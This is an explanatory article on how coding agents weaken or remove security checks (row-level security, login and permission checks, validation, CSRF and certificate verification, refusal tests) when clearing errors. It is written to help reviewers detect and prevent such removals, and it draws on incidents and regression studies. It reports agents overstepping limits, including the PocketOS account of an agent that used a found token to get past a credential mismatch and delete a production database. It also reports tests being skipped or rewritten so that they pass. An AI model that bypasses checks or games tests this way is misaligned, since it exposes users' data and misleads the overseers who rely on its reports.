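# Why language models remove security checks when code fails, and how to prevent it

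## Security checks, error messages and the repair loop

A security check is code or configuration that blocks an operation to protect data or a system. Examples are a login form that rejects wrong passwords and a database rule that hides one customer's records from another. When a language model debugs a failing program, it sometimes finds that a check caused the failure. It can then correct the code that the check blocked, or it can delete, weaken or bypass the check. Deleting, weakening and bypassing all count as removal because they get the program running again with less protection than before.

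Most error messages report a fault, such as a misspelled variable or a server that is down. A security check makes some operations fail on purpose. The resulting errors reach the program the same way faults do, often in the same words, so no one can tell from the message alone whether something broke or the check worked as intended.

Web applications lean on three kinds of check in particular. Input validation tests whether a value has a form that the program can safely handle. Without it, according to MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, an attacker can send input that the rest of the application does not expect, and may end up running code of their own. One line of JavaScript can validate a quantity:

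```js
if (!(quantity >= 1 && quantity <= 100)) throw new Error("Invalid quantity");
```

The line specifies which values to accept and rejects everything else. MDN's *Input validation*, part of a widely used reference for web developers, recommends this form (an allowlist) over a list of values to reject, because an allowlist also blocks values the author didn't think of. For example, if `quantity` holds the word "many", every comparison with a number is false, so the line above rejects it, while a line that rejects only when `quantity < 1 || quantity > 100` lets it through.

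Authentication establishes who is asking:

```js
if (!session.user) return res.status(401).send("Sign in first");
```

Authorization decides what that person may do:

```js
if (invoice.owner_id !== session.user.id) return res.status(403).send("Forbidden");
```

The standard web codes 401 and 403 mean "not signed in" and "not permitted". Authentication comes first, as IEEE's *Authorization* explains, but passing it doesn't establish what a user is allowed to do. The *Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, gives the example of a site with ordinary users and administrators. Both have proved who they are, but only the administrators may perform administrative tasks.

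Suppose a request for an invoice returns "403 Forbidden". Someone other than the owner may have made the request, in which case the authorization check worked correctly. The owner may have made it, but a bug elsewhere in the application attached the wrong user to the session. Or the check itself may be wrong, comparing the user with the person who entered the invoice instead of with its owner. The response is the same in all three cases, but the check needs editing only in the last.

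### Row-level security in PostgreSQL

An application can leave authorization decisions to its database. In PostgreSQL, a feature called row-level security decides whether the current user may read or write each row of a table. It is off by default, and while it is off, anyone with the ordinary privilege to query a table can query all of its rows, according to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*. Once the table's owner enables it, users subject to it can't see or change any row until a policy allows it.

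A policy can have two conditions, which PostgreSQL evaluates row by row. The USING condition applies to existing rows. *Row Level Security*, from the documentation of the PostgreSQL hosting company Supabase, compares it to an extra WHERE clause on every query, because rows that do not meet the condition are left out of the result. The WITH CHECK condition applies to the proposed contents of a row when someone inserts or updates it. If a policy can have both conditions but has only USING, PostgreSQL also applies that condition to the proposed contents.

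PostgreSQL hides a row without raising an error if the USING condition is false or null (SQL's marker for a missing value), as its *CREATE POLICY* documentation specifies. If the WITH CHECK condition is false or null, PostgreSQL raises an error and aborts the whole command.

The PostgreSQL manual shows both with a table modelled on a Unix password file. A user called Alice may change her own entry, but she may choose her login shell only from a fixed list. When she changes her own name, the database reports one updated row. When she tries to change the administrator's name, it reports `UPDATE 0`, the same result as a command that matched no rows. If she picks a shell that is not on the list, she gets an error about the new row. If she tries to delete from the table, she gets "permission denied". That error comes from grants, an older layer of PostgreSQL, separate from policies, that determines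 whether a database identity (a role) may perform an operation on a table at all.

A missing grant is easy to confuse with a refusal by a policy's WITH CHECK clause, because both produce error code 42501, as Supabase's table of refusals shows. The missing grant may be an oversight in the set-up, or the developer may have withheld it on purpose. When a request fails that the policy should allow, Supabase advises checking the grants before changing the policy.

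Silently filtering rows can be more dangerous than raising an error. A backup, for instance, might omit every row that a policy hides. To prevent this, PostgreSQL's `row_security` setting can be switched off, which makes the database raise an error whenever a policy would have filtered the result. Switching it off does not remove the protection, although the name suggests that it does.

Several policies can apply to one table. By default, PostgreSQL joins them with OR, so a row needs to satisfy only one of them. Adding a looser policy can therefore allow rows that a strict policy would block, even though the strict policy is unchanged. A developer can mark a policy as restrictive, and PostgreSQL then requires it in addition to the others.

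Some identities skip the policies altogether. Superusers always do, and so do roles with an attribute called BYPASSRLS. The owner of a table normally does too, unless the owner has forced row-level security to apply to their own access. Views are a further way round. Supabase warns that a view, which is a stored query that other queries can treat as a table, usually runs with its creator's rights and so hands out rows that the policies on the underlying table would withhold. (Since version 15 of PostgreSQL, one option on the view closes that gap.)

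### The invoices example

Take a small billing application on Supabase. Its users sign in, create invoices and look at their own. The table and its policy are as follows:

```sql
create table invoices (
  id       bigint generated always as identity primary key,
  owner_id uuid,
  amount   numeric not null
);

alter table invoices enable row level security;

create policy "owners only" on invoices
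  to authenticated
  using      (auth.uid() = owner_id)
  with check (auth.uid() = owner_id);
```

The function `auth.uid()` returns the identifier of the user making the request, and `authenticated` is the role Supabase assigns to signed-in users. The grants are in place. A signed-in user may read, change, delete and create only invoices whose `owner_id` matches their own identifier.

The application saves an invoice from code on its server, acting on behalf of the signed-in user:

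```js
await supabase.from("invoices").insert({ amount: 250 });
```

The insert leaves `owner_id` empty. PostgreSQL compares the user's identifier with null, and in SQL that comparison yields null, which is not good enough for WITH CHECK. The database refuses the row:

```text
new row violates row-level security policy for table "invoices"
```

This message identifies the policy mechanism and the table, but not the empty `owner_id` column. A stranger trying to plant an invoice in another customer's account would get the same message. Declaring the column `not null` would not have produced a more helpful one, because PostgreSQL enforces the policy's WITH CHECK condition before any other constraint.

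### The repair loop

The developer passes the problem to a coding agent: a language model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results in a loop. The program around the model, often called the harness, carries out whatever the model requests. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for OpenAI's agent Codex, and for the missing invoice it would run roughly like this:

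1. The harness assembles a prompt. In Codex it holds general instructions, a list of tools, a description of which folders and network connections the agent may use, any instructions that the user or project supplies, the working directory, and finally the user's request: "Saving an invoice fails. Please fix it." The model does not yet have the application's code, and it has the error only if the user pasted it in.
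2. The model requests a command that reproduces the failure. The harness runs the command and appends its output to the prompt. Now the model has the error message.
3. The model asks for files, perhaps the server code that saves invoices and the SQL file with the policy. Their contents join the prompt. What the model knows of the application is what it has opened, plus whatever it can guess.
4. The model edits a file or runs a database command, and the harness returns the result.
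5. The model runs the failing command again. If an error comes back, the cycle resumes with the new message. If none does, the model will usually write a closing message to the user, and the loop ends.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes much the same sequence for the company's coding agent, in three phases: gather context, take action and verify results. In an example from Anthropic's guide for developers who build on the agent, a user asks it to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. Over four turns, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the source and test files, edits the source, runs the tests again and reports, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now."

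Verification in that example means rerunning what failed before. This is a sensible way to check whether a fault is gone, but it is much weaker when a security check has blocked the operation, because the rerun gives the same clean output whether the model corrected the caller or removed the check. In Bolin's account, the loop stops when the model produces a message to the user instead of another tool request, and the harness does not check whether strangers can now read protected data. The model will find out whether they can only if it runs a command that tries a forbidden operation, or if the project already has a test that does.

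The prompt may also lack the reason for the policy. The SQL file shows that `owner_id` must match the user, but the developer may not have written down that customers compete with one another or that a contract promises them confidentiality. Even if the developer explained this at the start of a long session, the explanation may be lost. When the prompt approaches the model's size limit, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may drop out. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a project file, which the harness inserts again with every request.

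An agent can also change things outside the faulty code. Claude Code can run any terminal command that its user could, subject to the permissions the user sets, and if the user has database access, that can include changing a policy. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can undo the edit, but Anthropic notes that these copies do not cover actions on remote systems such as databases. Rewinding the session therefore will not restore row-level security that the agent has disabled on a live database.

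Permissions are also checks, and their refusals enter the loop the same way. When a user's settings forbid a tool call, the model receives a rejection message as the result. According to Anthropic, it then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Agents are useful largely because they try something else after a failure, but whether users welcome this after a refusal depends on what the agent tries.

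### Four repairs

At least four changes would let the invoice through.

1. **Disable row-level security.** The command is `alter table invoices disable row level security;`. The policy stays in the database, where PostgreSQL ignores it, and access now depends on the grants alone. On many existing Supabase projects a new table starts with full read and write grants even for visitors who have not signed in. Unless someone has revoked them, anybody who can reach the application can read, alter and delete every invoice.

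2. **Replace both policy conditions with `true`.** The command is `alter policy "owners only" on invoices using (true) with check (true);`. Row-level security remains enabled and a policy named "owners only" remains attached to the table, but every signed-in customer can now read and change every other customer's invoices. Visitors who have not signed in stay out, since the policy still applies only to the `authenticated` role.

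3. **Connect with a privileged key.** Every request to a Supabase project carries a key that identifies the calling application, as distinct from the person using it. Supabase's *API keys* describes two current types. The publishable key is safe to ship in a web page, because it reaches only what the policies allow. The secret key maps to a role with the BYPASSRLS attribute, so a connection that uses it skips every policy. Swapping one key for the other in the server code changes nothing in the database. Supabase does intend secret keys for servers, provided that the server runs its own authorization checks, and the billing application has none.

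4. **Set `owner_id` correctly.** The server code takes the identifier from the user's verified session and includes it in the row: `insert({ amount: 250, owner_id: user.id })`. The policy compares the two values, finds them equal and admits the row. It still refuses an invoice that names somebody else.

All four make the error disappear. Only the last keeps the protection.

The first three changes are familiar mistakes. React Doctor, a tool that scans source code for known faulty patterns, has a rule against disabling row-level security on a table that clients can reach, using `true` as the condition for writes, or keeping the privileged key anywhere but on the server. The rule isn't evidence of how often people or models make these changes.

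Disabling, loosening or bypassing the policy also leaves the original bug in place, because the new invoice still has no owner. If the server uses the secret key only for saving and still reads invoices through the ordinary connection, the customer who just created the invoice won't find it in the list, because the USING condition hides the row without raising an error. Columbia DAPLab, a research group that analysed five coding agents, found that the most serious failures were often silent in this way. The code appears to run, but the application does not do what the user asked.

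## Recognising a removed check in a code change

A reviewer usually sees a repair as a diff, which marks each deleted line with a minus sign and each added line with a plus sign. Disabling the invoice policy would take up one line of the diff, and most removals are about that small. They have at least eight recognisable forms. A line in one of these forms is a reason to ask which request the old code refused and whether anything still refuses it. It does not prove a removal, since the team may have moved the check elsewhere or decided to open the data to everyone.

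In one version of the billing application, the server connects to the database with the secret key and does its own authorization. No database policy would block a request that this code wrongly allows, so deleting one line can remove all the protection.

### Deleting a validation function

```diff
- const invoice = validateInvoice(req.body);
+ const invoice = req.body;
```

A customer uploads a spreadsheet with "3 pcs" in the quantity column, and the validator rejects it with the error `Invalid quantity`. Extracting the number before validation would fix the upload. Deleting the validation call would also let the upload through, but any client could then send a quantity of -100 and turn a bill into a credit.

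Reviewers can easily spot a deleted call to a security check, but they are more likely to miss a change inside the check function, such as a removed rule or a `throw` replaced with a `console.warn`.

### Making a condition always true

The blunt version is `if (true)`, or `using (true)` in a database policy. Reviewers are more likely to miss a condition that gives way in only one situation:

```diff
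- if (!allowedIds.includes(user.id)) return refuse();
+ if (allowedIds.length && !allowedIds.includes(user.id)) return refuse();
```

Suppose someone installs the application on a new server and forgets to fill in the list of permitted users, so everybody gets "403 Forbidden". A code change clears the error by admitting everybody whenever the list is empty, which also gives access to any stranger who finds a new installation. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public list of vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code, includes a flaw of this kind in OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can reach through chat programs. In two versions from February 2026, an allowlist with no user IDs admitted anyone who could message the agent on one of its chat channels.

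With row-level security, there may be no error message to prompt the change. If a developer enables it but writes no policy, the application shows an empty page. A commenter in a Supabase discussion points out that people then conclude row-level security is the problem. Adding a policy with `using (true)` brings back the user's rows but also exposes everyone else's.

### Exempting a route from login

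```diff
- app.get("/invoices/:id/pdf", requireLogin, sendPdf);
+ app.get("/invoices/:id/pdf", sendPdf);
```

In one example, a model removes the login check on invoice downloads after a request fails with a 401 error. The request may have failed because an accounting program fetches the PDF without the customer's session. Without the check, anyone who knows an invoice's address can download it. The database numbers invoices in sequence, so an attacker can find the addresses by counting upwards. A link that expires and opens a single invoice would have given the accounting program access without exposing the other invoices.

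Some applications keep a list of public paths instead. Adding `/api` to such a list can exempt every route beneath it, including routes added later.

### Catching and discarding the refusal

```diff
- await requireOwner(user, invoice);
+ try { await requireOwner(user, invoice); } catch (err) { console.warn(err); }
  await deleteInvoice(invoice.id);
```

`requireOwner` throws an error if the user doesn't own the invoice. If no other code catches the error, the request ends in "500 Internal Server Error", which looks like a crash, and a `try` block is a common fix for a crash. After this edit, `requireOwner` still runs and throws, but the server only logs a warning and then deletes the invoice, so any signed-in customer can delete anyone's invoices.

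Whether the invoice is deleted depends on where the `try` block ends. If the block also contained the deletion, the error would skip that line and the invoice would remain. The only problem would be that the user wouldn't find out the request had failed.

### Switching to a more privileged identity

Replacing Supabase's publishable key with the secret key is the plainest example. If the key sits in the server's environment settings, the swap may not appear in the diff at all. A view can have the same effect in an application that relies on row-level policies:

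```diff
- create view invoice_totals with (security_invoker = true) as
+ create view invoice_totals as
    select owner_id, sum(amount) from invoices group by owner_id;
```

The deleted option, `security_invoker`, keeps a view from bypassing the policies. It also makes the view depend on the customer's own grants, so if the customer has no grant on the table, PostgreSQL reports `permission denied for table invoices`. Deleting the option clears the error, but it also lets any customer who may query the view read every other customer's total. Supabase (2026) reports that it kept seeing coding agents create views without this option.

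### Turning off a protection in configuration

Many protections are controlled by a single setting. The error message often includes the protection's name, so searching for the message quickly turns up that setting.

| Before | After | Typical error | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| `requests.get(url)` | `requests.get(url, verify=False)` | `CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED` | Someone on the network can pose as the other server, then read or alter the traffic |
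| `def pay(request):` | `@csrf_exempt` above the same line | `CSRF verification failed` | Another website can make a signed-in user's browser submit a payment |
| `cors({ origin: APP_URL, credentials: true })` | `cors({ origin: true, credentials: true })` | `blocked by CORS policy` | Another website can use the visitor's session and read the answers |
| `"Action": "s3:GetObject"` | `"Action": "*"` | `AccessDenied` | Whoever steals the credential can also overwrite and delete |

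The first row concerns certificate verification, which confirms that a program is connected to the right server. The second concerns cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which a page on another website submits a request in the user's name. The check in the third row restricts which websites (origins) may read the application's responses, and the one in the last row limits what a cloud credential may do.

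A model may loosen the allowed origins over two turns of the repair loop. It first allows `*`, meaning any origin. Browsers reject that wildcard for requests that carry a user's cookies, so a second error follows. The model then makes the server copy the request's origin into its reply, which browsers accept. This is more dangerous than the wildcard because it works for signed-in users.

The program qui, a web interface for managing file downloads, had this setting up to version 1.14.1. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-30924* (2026), a malicious page could act as any logged-in user who opened it, steal keys and account credentials, and perhaps take over the whole system through a feature for running external programs. Georgia Tech SSLab links the flaw to Claude Code, but its entry doesn't record whether qui ever had a stricter setting.

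### Moving the check to the browser only

```diff
  // on the server
- if (!session.user.isAdmin) return res.status(403).end();
  // in the page
+ {user.isAdmin && <DeleteButton />}
```

If an ordinary user complains that clicking "Delete" returns a 403 error, a code change might add a line that hides the button from people who can't use it and delete the server's permission check, which the new line seems to replace. Hiding the button is a sensible improvement and is enough to stop the complaint. But without the server's check, an attacker can send the deletion request directly, and the server will carry it out.

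### Deleting the test that guarded the check

```diff
- test("a stranger cannot open an invoice", async () => {
+ test.skip("a stranger cannot open an invoice", async () => {
    const res = await getInvoice(id, { as: stranger });
    expect(res.status).toBe(403);
  });
```

A refusal test attempts a forbidden operation and passes only if the application refuses it. For example, a test might request an invoice as a user who isn't allowed to see it. If it fails with `Expected: 403, Received: 200`, the application returned the invoice, quite possibly because of an edit made a few minutes earlier. Skipping the test gives an attacker no new access, but it removes the team's warning that the access exists.

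Changing the expected status to 200 is worse, because the test then passes without the check and will fail when somebody restores it. A later developer or agent may "fix" that failure by removing the check again.

### Telling removal from omission

Much insecure code never had a check to remove. Such an omission can leave the same hole as a removal, but fixing it requires someone to work out who should have access, whereas a removed check can be restored from the old code. Supabase repeatedly saw agents skip row-level policies on parts of the database that clients can reach, which is an omission when the tables are new.

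An inspection of the running application can't separate the two, but version history often can. For a login requirement, the search might be:

```text
git log -p -S"requireLogin" -- server/
```

Git, the most common version control system, can list every commit that changed how often a check's name, such as `requireLogin`, occurs in the server's files, together with the changes. If one commit adds `requireLogin` to a route and a later one deletes it without a replacement, the check was removed. If the route never had it and no other code did the same job, the check was omitted. When somebody has rewritten a condition in place, `git log -L` shows each version of a chosen line.

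It would be a mistake to look only for deleted lines. `@csrf_exempt` and `verify=False` are additions. So, usually, is a change to a database policy, because teams tend to keep such changes in a series of SQL files called migrations. The old file still contains `enable row level security`, and a new file disables it:

```diff
+ alter table invoices disable row level security;
```

Version history also has gaps. A developer who changes a policy in the database's web dashboard may leave no commit. An agent may write a check, be blocked by it and delete it before anyone commits the work. The history then looks as if the agent never wrote the check, and only the agent's transcript shows the removal.

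Vibe Security Radar uses version history to trace published vulnerabilities to AI tools. It starts from the commit that fixed a vulnerability and runs `git blame`, a command that identifies the last commit to change each line. It then searches the earlier commits for signatures left by AI tools, such as a co-author line, and has a language model judge whether a commit with such a signature introduced the flaw. By 24 March 2026, the project had scanned 46,831 advisories, 24 per cent of which had a fix, and had linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools. The count omits closed-source code and code from AI tools that leave no signature.

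Git blame works poorly for deletions because a deleted line has no entry to look up. The public list describes each flaw but doesn't separate checks that were removed from checks that were never written. To tell them apart, someone would have to read the code as it was before the signed commit.

### Lovable and CVE-2025-48757

Lovable is a service that builds web applications from a conversation with a model. The applications' pages typically query a database straight from the visitor's browser, so row-level security has to enforce the access limits that a server would otherwise enforce. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes finding in March of that year that Linkable, a site built with Lovable, returned its whole table of users to anyone who edited one of the page's requests. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable. He and a colleague then wrote a script that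 opened the home pages of 1,645 showcased projects and tried the same edit on the requests it captured. It found inadequate row-level security at 303 addresses in 170 projects, about 10 per cent of those scanned. The exposed data included payment details and keys to other services.

The published accounts describe the flaw differently. Palmer calls the configuration on Linkable "absent". Palmer's formal advisory, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), describes "missing or insufficient" policies across Lovable projects. The entry in the United States' National Vulnerability Database (NVD), *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), uses "insufficient" and classifies the flaw as incorrect authorization. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) defines that class as covering products that perform an authorization check but do so incorrectly.

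In Linkable's case in March 2025, the security check was most likely never added, rather than added and later removed. The disclosure notice to Lovable supports this, since it says lax policies may be the default unless the user asks for something stricter. It is unclear whether the projects in the scan omitted checks or removed them, because the script recorded only what each database returned at the time, and none of these accounts draws on the projects' version histories.

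Palmer tested Linkable again in May. Row-level security now appeared to work for signed-in requests, but Palmer could still read and write freely by removing the authorization header, and inserted a record marked "paid" without paying. Somebody had apparently written a check by then, but it covered only some requests. Nothing in the account suggests that an earlier check had covered more.

Lovable disputes the vulnerability record. According to NVD, the company says each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. That position concerns who should have written the policies, and it doesn't establish whether any existed and were later removed.

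### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents whose founder, Matt Schlicht, said publicly that AI had written all of its code. On 31 January 2026, the security company Wiz reported that anyone could read and change its database using the publishable key in the site's JavaScript. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* lists 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations among the exposed data. An attacker could have used these tokens to post as any agent on the platform.

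The reports by Wiz and SecurityBrief UK don't establish whether somebody removed Moltbook's row-level security or never enabled it. Wiz writes that it "was missing", and SecurityBrief UK that Moltbook "had not enabled" protections in the database, which both suggest an omission. But Wiz examined the site from outside, where a table on which somebody disabled row-level security the week before looks the same as one that never had it. Neither report cites a commit or a migration, and Schlicht's remark about who wrote the code doesn't show which happened.

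The repair took several attempts. The first fix protected the tables with the most sensitive data, but Wiz was able to edit other people's posts about an hour later because write access to public tables was still open.

### A removal on Lovable's own platform

The clearest example of a removed check among the public incidents is in Lovable's own software. According to Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026), the company spent part of 2025 restricting access to the chat histories and source code of users' public projects. In February 2026, a backend change made them accessible again. Until 20 April, any Lovable user with a link to a public project could potentially read both. This was a security regression, meaning that a protection worked before a change and failed after it.

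The Stack's *Lovable spews user data, says chats were meant to be publicly accessible* quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had accidentally re-enabled access to chats "while unifying permissions in our backend". By Lovable's account, then, this happened during a reorganisation of the code. Neither text mentions an error that someone was trying to clear, or says whether a model wrote the change.

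Outside researchers began reporting the problem on 22 February. The people who sorted incoming reports for Lovable closed these reports because their internal documents still described the access as intended. The 2025 code changes that had blocked the access would have shown that it was not. Testing a new project might also have misled them, because a researcher quoted by The Stack got a 403 for a project created in April 2026 but said that Lovable had never patched existing projects.

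### Evidence of an agent switching off a check

None of these incidents has a commit or agent log showing a model switching off a check to clear an error. The closest public case happened at PocketOS, a start-up, in April 2026. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, said that a coding agent running in Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6 met a credential mismatch during a routine task. He said the agent looked for a way round it, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database and its backups (Sumsub, 2026).

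If Crane's account is right, an error prompted the agent to switch to another identity, much as a developer might use the secret key. But the agent did this while running commands, and Crane mentions no edit to a check, so a reviewer reading the agent's code changes might have seen nothing wrong.

The closest match to the invoice example comes from a human developer. In *Hello guys I need help*, a thread in a chat archive for Kotlin programmers, the developer pastes the message `new row violates row-level security policy for table "notes"` and adds that everything works fine without row-level security. The failing request fills in only `title` and `content`, with no owner, so the bug may well be the same as in the invoice example.

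## How often repair by a model costs a check

Public incidents show that security checks go missing from model-written software, but not how often, because nobody counts the repairs that went well. A reviewer would want to know how often a model removes a check when someone asks it to fix an error caused by the check blocking an operation.

Six studies come close to measuring how often models remove security checks when repairing code, but none isolates deletions triggered by a runtime error. They give fairly good evidence that protections disappear when models rewrite code and that models often fail to add protections in the first place, but much weaker evidence that models delete checks outright.

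### Protections lost while repairing cloud configuration

The largest set of figures comes from tests on Terraform, a language for describing cloud servers, storage and networks in text files. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large write Terraform for 458 requests and then repair it. After each attempt, Terraform's validator checked for invalid syntax, and Checkov checked the file against security rules for Amazon's cloud. Checkov is a static analysis tool, so it searches the text for known faulty patterns without running anything. The model then received the problems and had up to five rounds to repair them.

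Agyekum and Santos varied the prompts and settings, and call a request run under one combination of these a "timeline". Their 5,968 timelines included 4,440 repair steps that had Checkov results from both before and after the step. They tracked 30 scanner rules and recorded a security regression whenever a rule passed before a step and failed after it.

One rule can apply to several parts of a file, which complicates counting regressions. Suppose a file describes two encrypted storage buckets, and the model's next version leaves one unencrypted. This counts as a regression under the inclusive count but not under the strict count, because the rule still passes for the other bucket.

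| Method | Timelines with a regression | Repair steps with a regression |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 823 (13.8%) | 1,103 (24.8%) |
| Strict | 194 (3.3%) | 231 (5.2%) |

Agyekum and Santos attribute most of the difference to bookkeeping and defend the strict figure. Their definition inflates the inclusive count. If a file has one encrypted and one unencrypted bucket and the model changes neither, the definition still yields a regression, because the rule passes for one bucket before the step and fails for the other after it. But the strict count misses real losses, including the bucket in the earlier example. They acknowledge this and advise people who run such systems to act on the inclusive figure. The true rate probably lies between the two.

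The 3.3 per cent is also an average over two groups with very different rates. In 2,226 timelines, the prompt included retrieved passages from security guidance and Terraform's documentation, and none had a strict regression. All 194 strict regressions came from the other 3,742 timelines, a rate of about 5 per cent. The passages may have helped, but the logs don't record which model produced the runs without them, so the two groups may simply contain different mixes of models.

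A program then sorted the regressions by cause:

| Cause | What the program looked for | Inclusive | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restructuring | The number of resource blocks changes by two or more, or a type of resource appears or disappears | 871 | 158 |
| Argument removal | The diff removes a line with a security-related setting | 40 | 19 |
| Drift | The two versions are nearly identical | 171 | 46 |
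| Unclassified | Anything else | 21 | 8 |

Argument removal is the category closest to a deleted check. Its 19 strict cases make up 8 per cent of the strict regressions and about 0.4 per cent of all repair steps. The program tried the causes in the order of the table and stopped at the first match, so if a model split one bucket into three and left out the encryption setting, the program recorded only restructuring. An unknown number of the 158 restructuring cases therefore also include a deletion. Some of the 19 may not be deletions, since a diff shows a changed value as one removed line and one added line. Agyekum and Santos did not compare the program's labels with human judgement.

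Some of these regressions also don't involve a security check. Of the 282 strict rule failures, 120 concerned networking, 61 encryption and only 26 access control. Another 38 concerned logging, which records operations but doesn't block any.

The more important difference from the invoice example is that the prompt told the models to write secure configuration, and the error messages included the security rules that the file broke. If a model dropped an encryption setting, Checkov could report it in the next round, and in 44 per cent of the strict regressions the rule passed again later in the timeline. In the invoice example, the policy causes the error, so removing the policy clears the only error. Models would probably lose more checks under those conditions, but the Terraform figures can't confirm that.

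On the inclusive count, 28.1 per cent of steps that had just turned a file with invalid syntax into a valid one contained a regression, against 23.3 per cent of other steps. Under strict counting, the difference did not reach the study's threshold for significance. Timelines that never had a syntax error regressed more often than those that did (20.8 against 12.1 per cent), possibly because Checkov could inspect more of their steps. It therefore remains unclear whether fixing an ordinary error makes a model more likely to remove a protection.

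The size of the edit is a clearer signal. Steps with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the rest. A large rewrite in response to a small error is therefore suspicious, even if no single line looks like a deletion.

Data collection began in December 2024, and newer models may rewrite less. Agyekum and Santos ran each combination only once and describe even the strict 3.3 per cent as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

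### Losses during repeated refinement

Code can also lose protections when nothing has failed and the user only asks a model to improve it. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) took ten pieces of C and Java code that had passed expert review and checks by several analysis tools. They had GPT-4o revise each piece ten times in a row, without human intervention, for each of four kinds of request: make it faster, add features, make it more secure, or just improve it. They report that across the resulting 400 versions, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6 per cent after five rounds.

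That figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give its baseline. The original samples had no known vulnerabilities, so the increase must be relative to some later version. The figure also can't be compared directly with the 13.8 per cent from Terraform, which is a share of timelines rather than growth in the number of flaws.

In one case, GPT-4o was asked to optimise a memory-management function and removed its bounds checking in the first round. Bounds checking stops a program from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for it. In another, GPT-4o was asked just to improve a database function. In the second round it simplified the query and dropped its parameterisation, which keeps a user's input separate from the SQL command so the input can't run as a command. Both protections had worked, and there was no error to fix in either case.

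Asking for security helped but did not prevent new flaws. Across all rounds, Shukla and colleagues counted 38 vulnerabilities under security requests and 158 under feature requests.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* before testing the protective framework the paper is named after. They used 24 small Python and Java programs, each with working defences and its own functional tests, which check that permitted operations succeed. They put each program through ten rounds under each of four kinds of request, making 96 ten-round chains per model. With GPT-4o, the scanner Semgrep found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start in 43.7 per cent of the chains.

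The rate varied with the request, from 52.8 per cent for new features to 28.6 per cent for security hardening. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because the design gives every kind of request the same number of chains, yet the four rates average 41.0 per cent instead of 43.7. The discrepancy doesn't change the overall finding, but it is a reason not to rely on the decimal places.

Chen and colleagues then tested three other models. The share of chains that got worse was 10.5 per cent for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. These percentages can't be compared directly with the GPT-4o figure, because they count only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities, while the GPT-4o figure counts all severities. There is no high-severity figure for GPT-4o.

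Ten rounds of refinement barely changed the average number of serious flaws per chain. The average rose by 0.13 for GPT-5-Nano and fell by 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3. For the latter two models, refinement removed slightly more serious flaws than it added, even though a minority of programs got worse.

A vulnerability scanner is also a poor way to count lost checks, because it detects dangerous code and a deleted check leaves no code to detect. Chen and colleagues confirmed by hand one case in which a model deleted a function called `validate_user_input` after a user asked it to "simplify the code". The program still used parameterised queries, so neither Semgrep nor another scanner, CodeQL, reported a new vulnerability. The database was arguably still safe from SQL injection, but any other input the function used to reject could now reach it.

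Two other cases resemble removals that a reviewer might see after an operation fails. When asked to optimise performance, a model replaced specific error handling with an empty block that discarded every exception. When asked to add an administrator shortcut, a model created a path that skipped the permission checks. The scanners missed both. All three changes followed requests for different code rather than error messages.

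Chen and colleagues looked for losses of this kind by having Claude Opus 4.5 review programs before and after refinement. When GPT-5-Nano refined programs without any safeguard, 12.5 per cent of chains ended with more hidden security defects than they started with. Of the figures in the six studies, this may be the closest to a rate at which models weaken existing defences. But it counts both removed checks and new code that never had any, and it depends on a single model's reviews.

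### Checks that models never wrote

The evidence on omitted checks comes from patches that pass every available test, which program repair researchers call plausible whether or not they are correct. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, collected plausible patches that were insecure, which they call silent failures.

The study tested seven agent frameworks on 150 Python tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the model in each. In 85 tasks, the agent had to write a secure version of insecure code, and in the other 65 it had to repair a real vulnerability from an open-source project. This gave 1,030 usable runs. Automatic tools flagged 252 patches that passed the functional tests but looked insecure, and manual review confirmed 170 of them.

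It is tempting to divide 170 by 1,030 and report a failure rate of 16.5 per cent. But Bai and colleagues did not draw a representative sample. They chose the later batches of tasks to find more examples of patterns that were unclear or rare in the earlier ones. The useful result is the breakdown of the 170:

| Kind of failure | Cases | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 (48.2%) | The agent renames variables around a dangerous function call and keeps the call |
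| Introduction | 52 (30.6%) | The agent writes a secret key into the code |
| Inadequacy | 36 (21.2%) | The agent adds a defence that an attacker can get round |

"Omission" here covers more than missing checks. In 42 of the 82 cases, the agent kept a dangerous call that was already in the code. In 22, the code lacked an entire protection that the task required.

None of the ten subcategories is specifically for removing an existing check, although the 41 cases labelled as newly introduced vulnerabilities could include some removals. This doesn't show that removal is rare, because the tasks started from vulnerable code, so the relevant check was probably already missing in most of them.

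The screening may also have missed some of the omissions that matter most in web applications. One tool, Bandit, searches Python code for risky patterns. The other test scored a patch mainly on whether it combined user input with a dangerous function, such as one that runs system commands. Neither would necessarily flag a route whose only flaw is a missing login requirement.

Four of the frameworks, which produced 115 of the 170 failures, divide the work among model roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer. Bai and colleagues report that the reviewer rarely flagged the flaw. In one task, the program had to read a file that the user named. The planner did not include a step to restrict the user to a safe folder, the engineer implemented the plan as written, and the reviewer approved the result after checking that the feature was complete. An attacker could then request files from elsewhere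 on the server.

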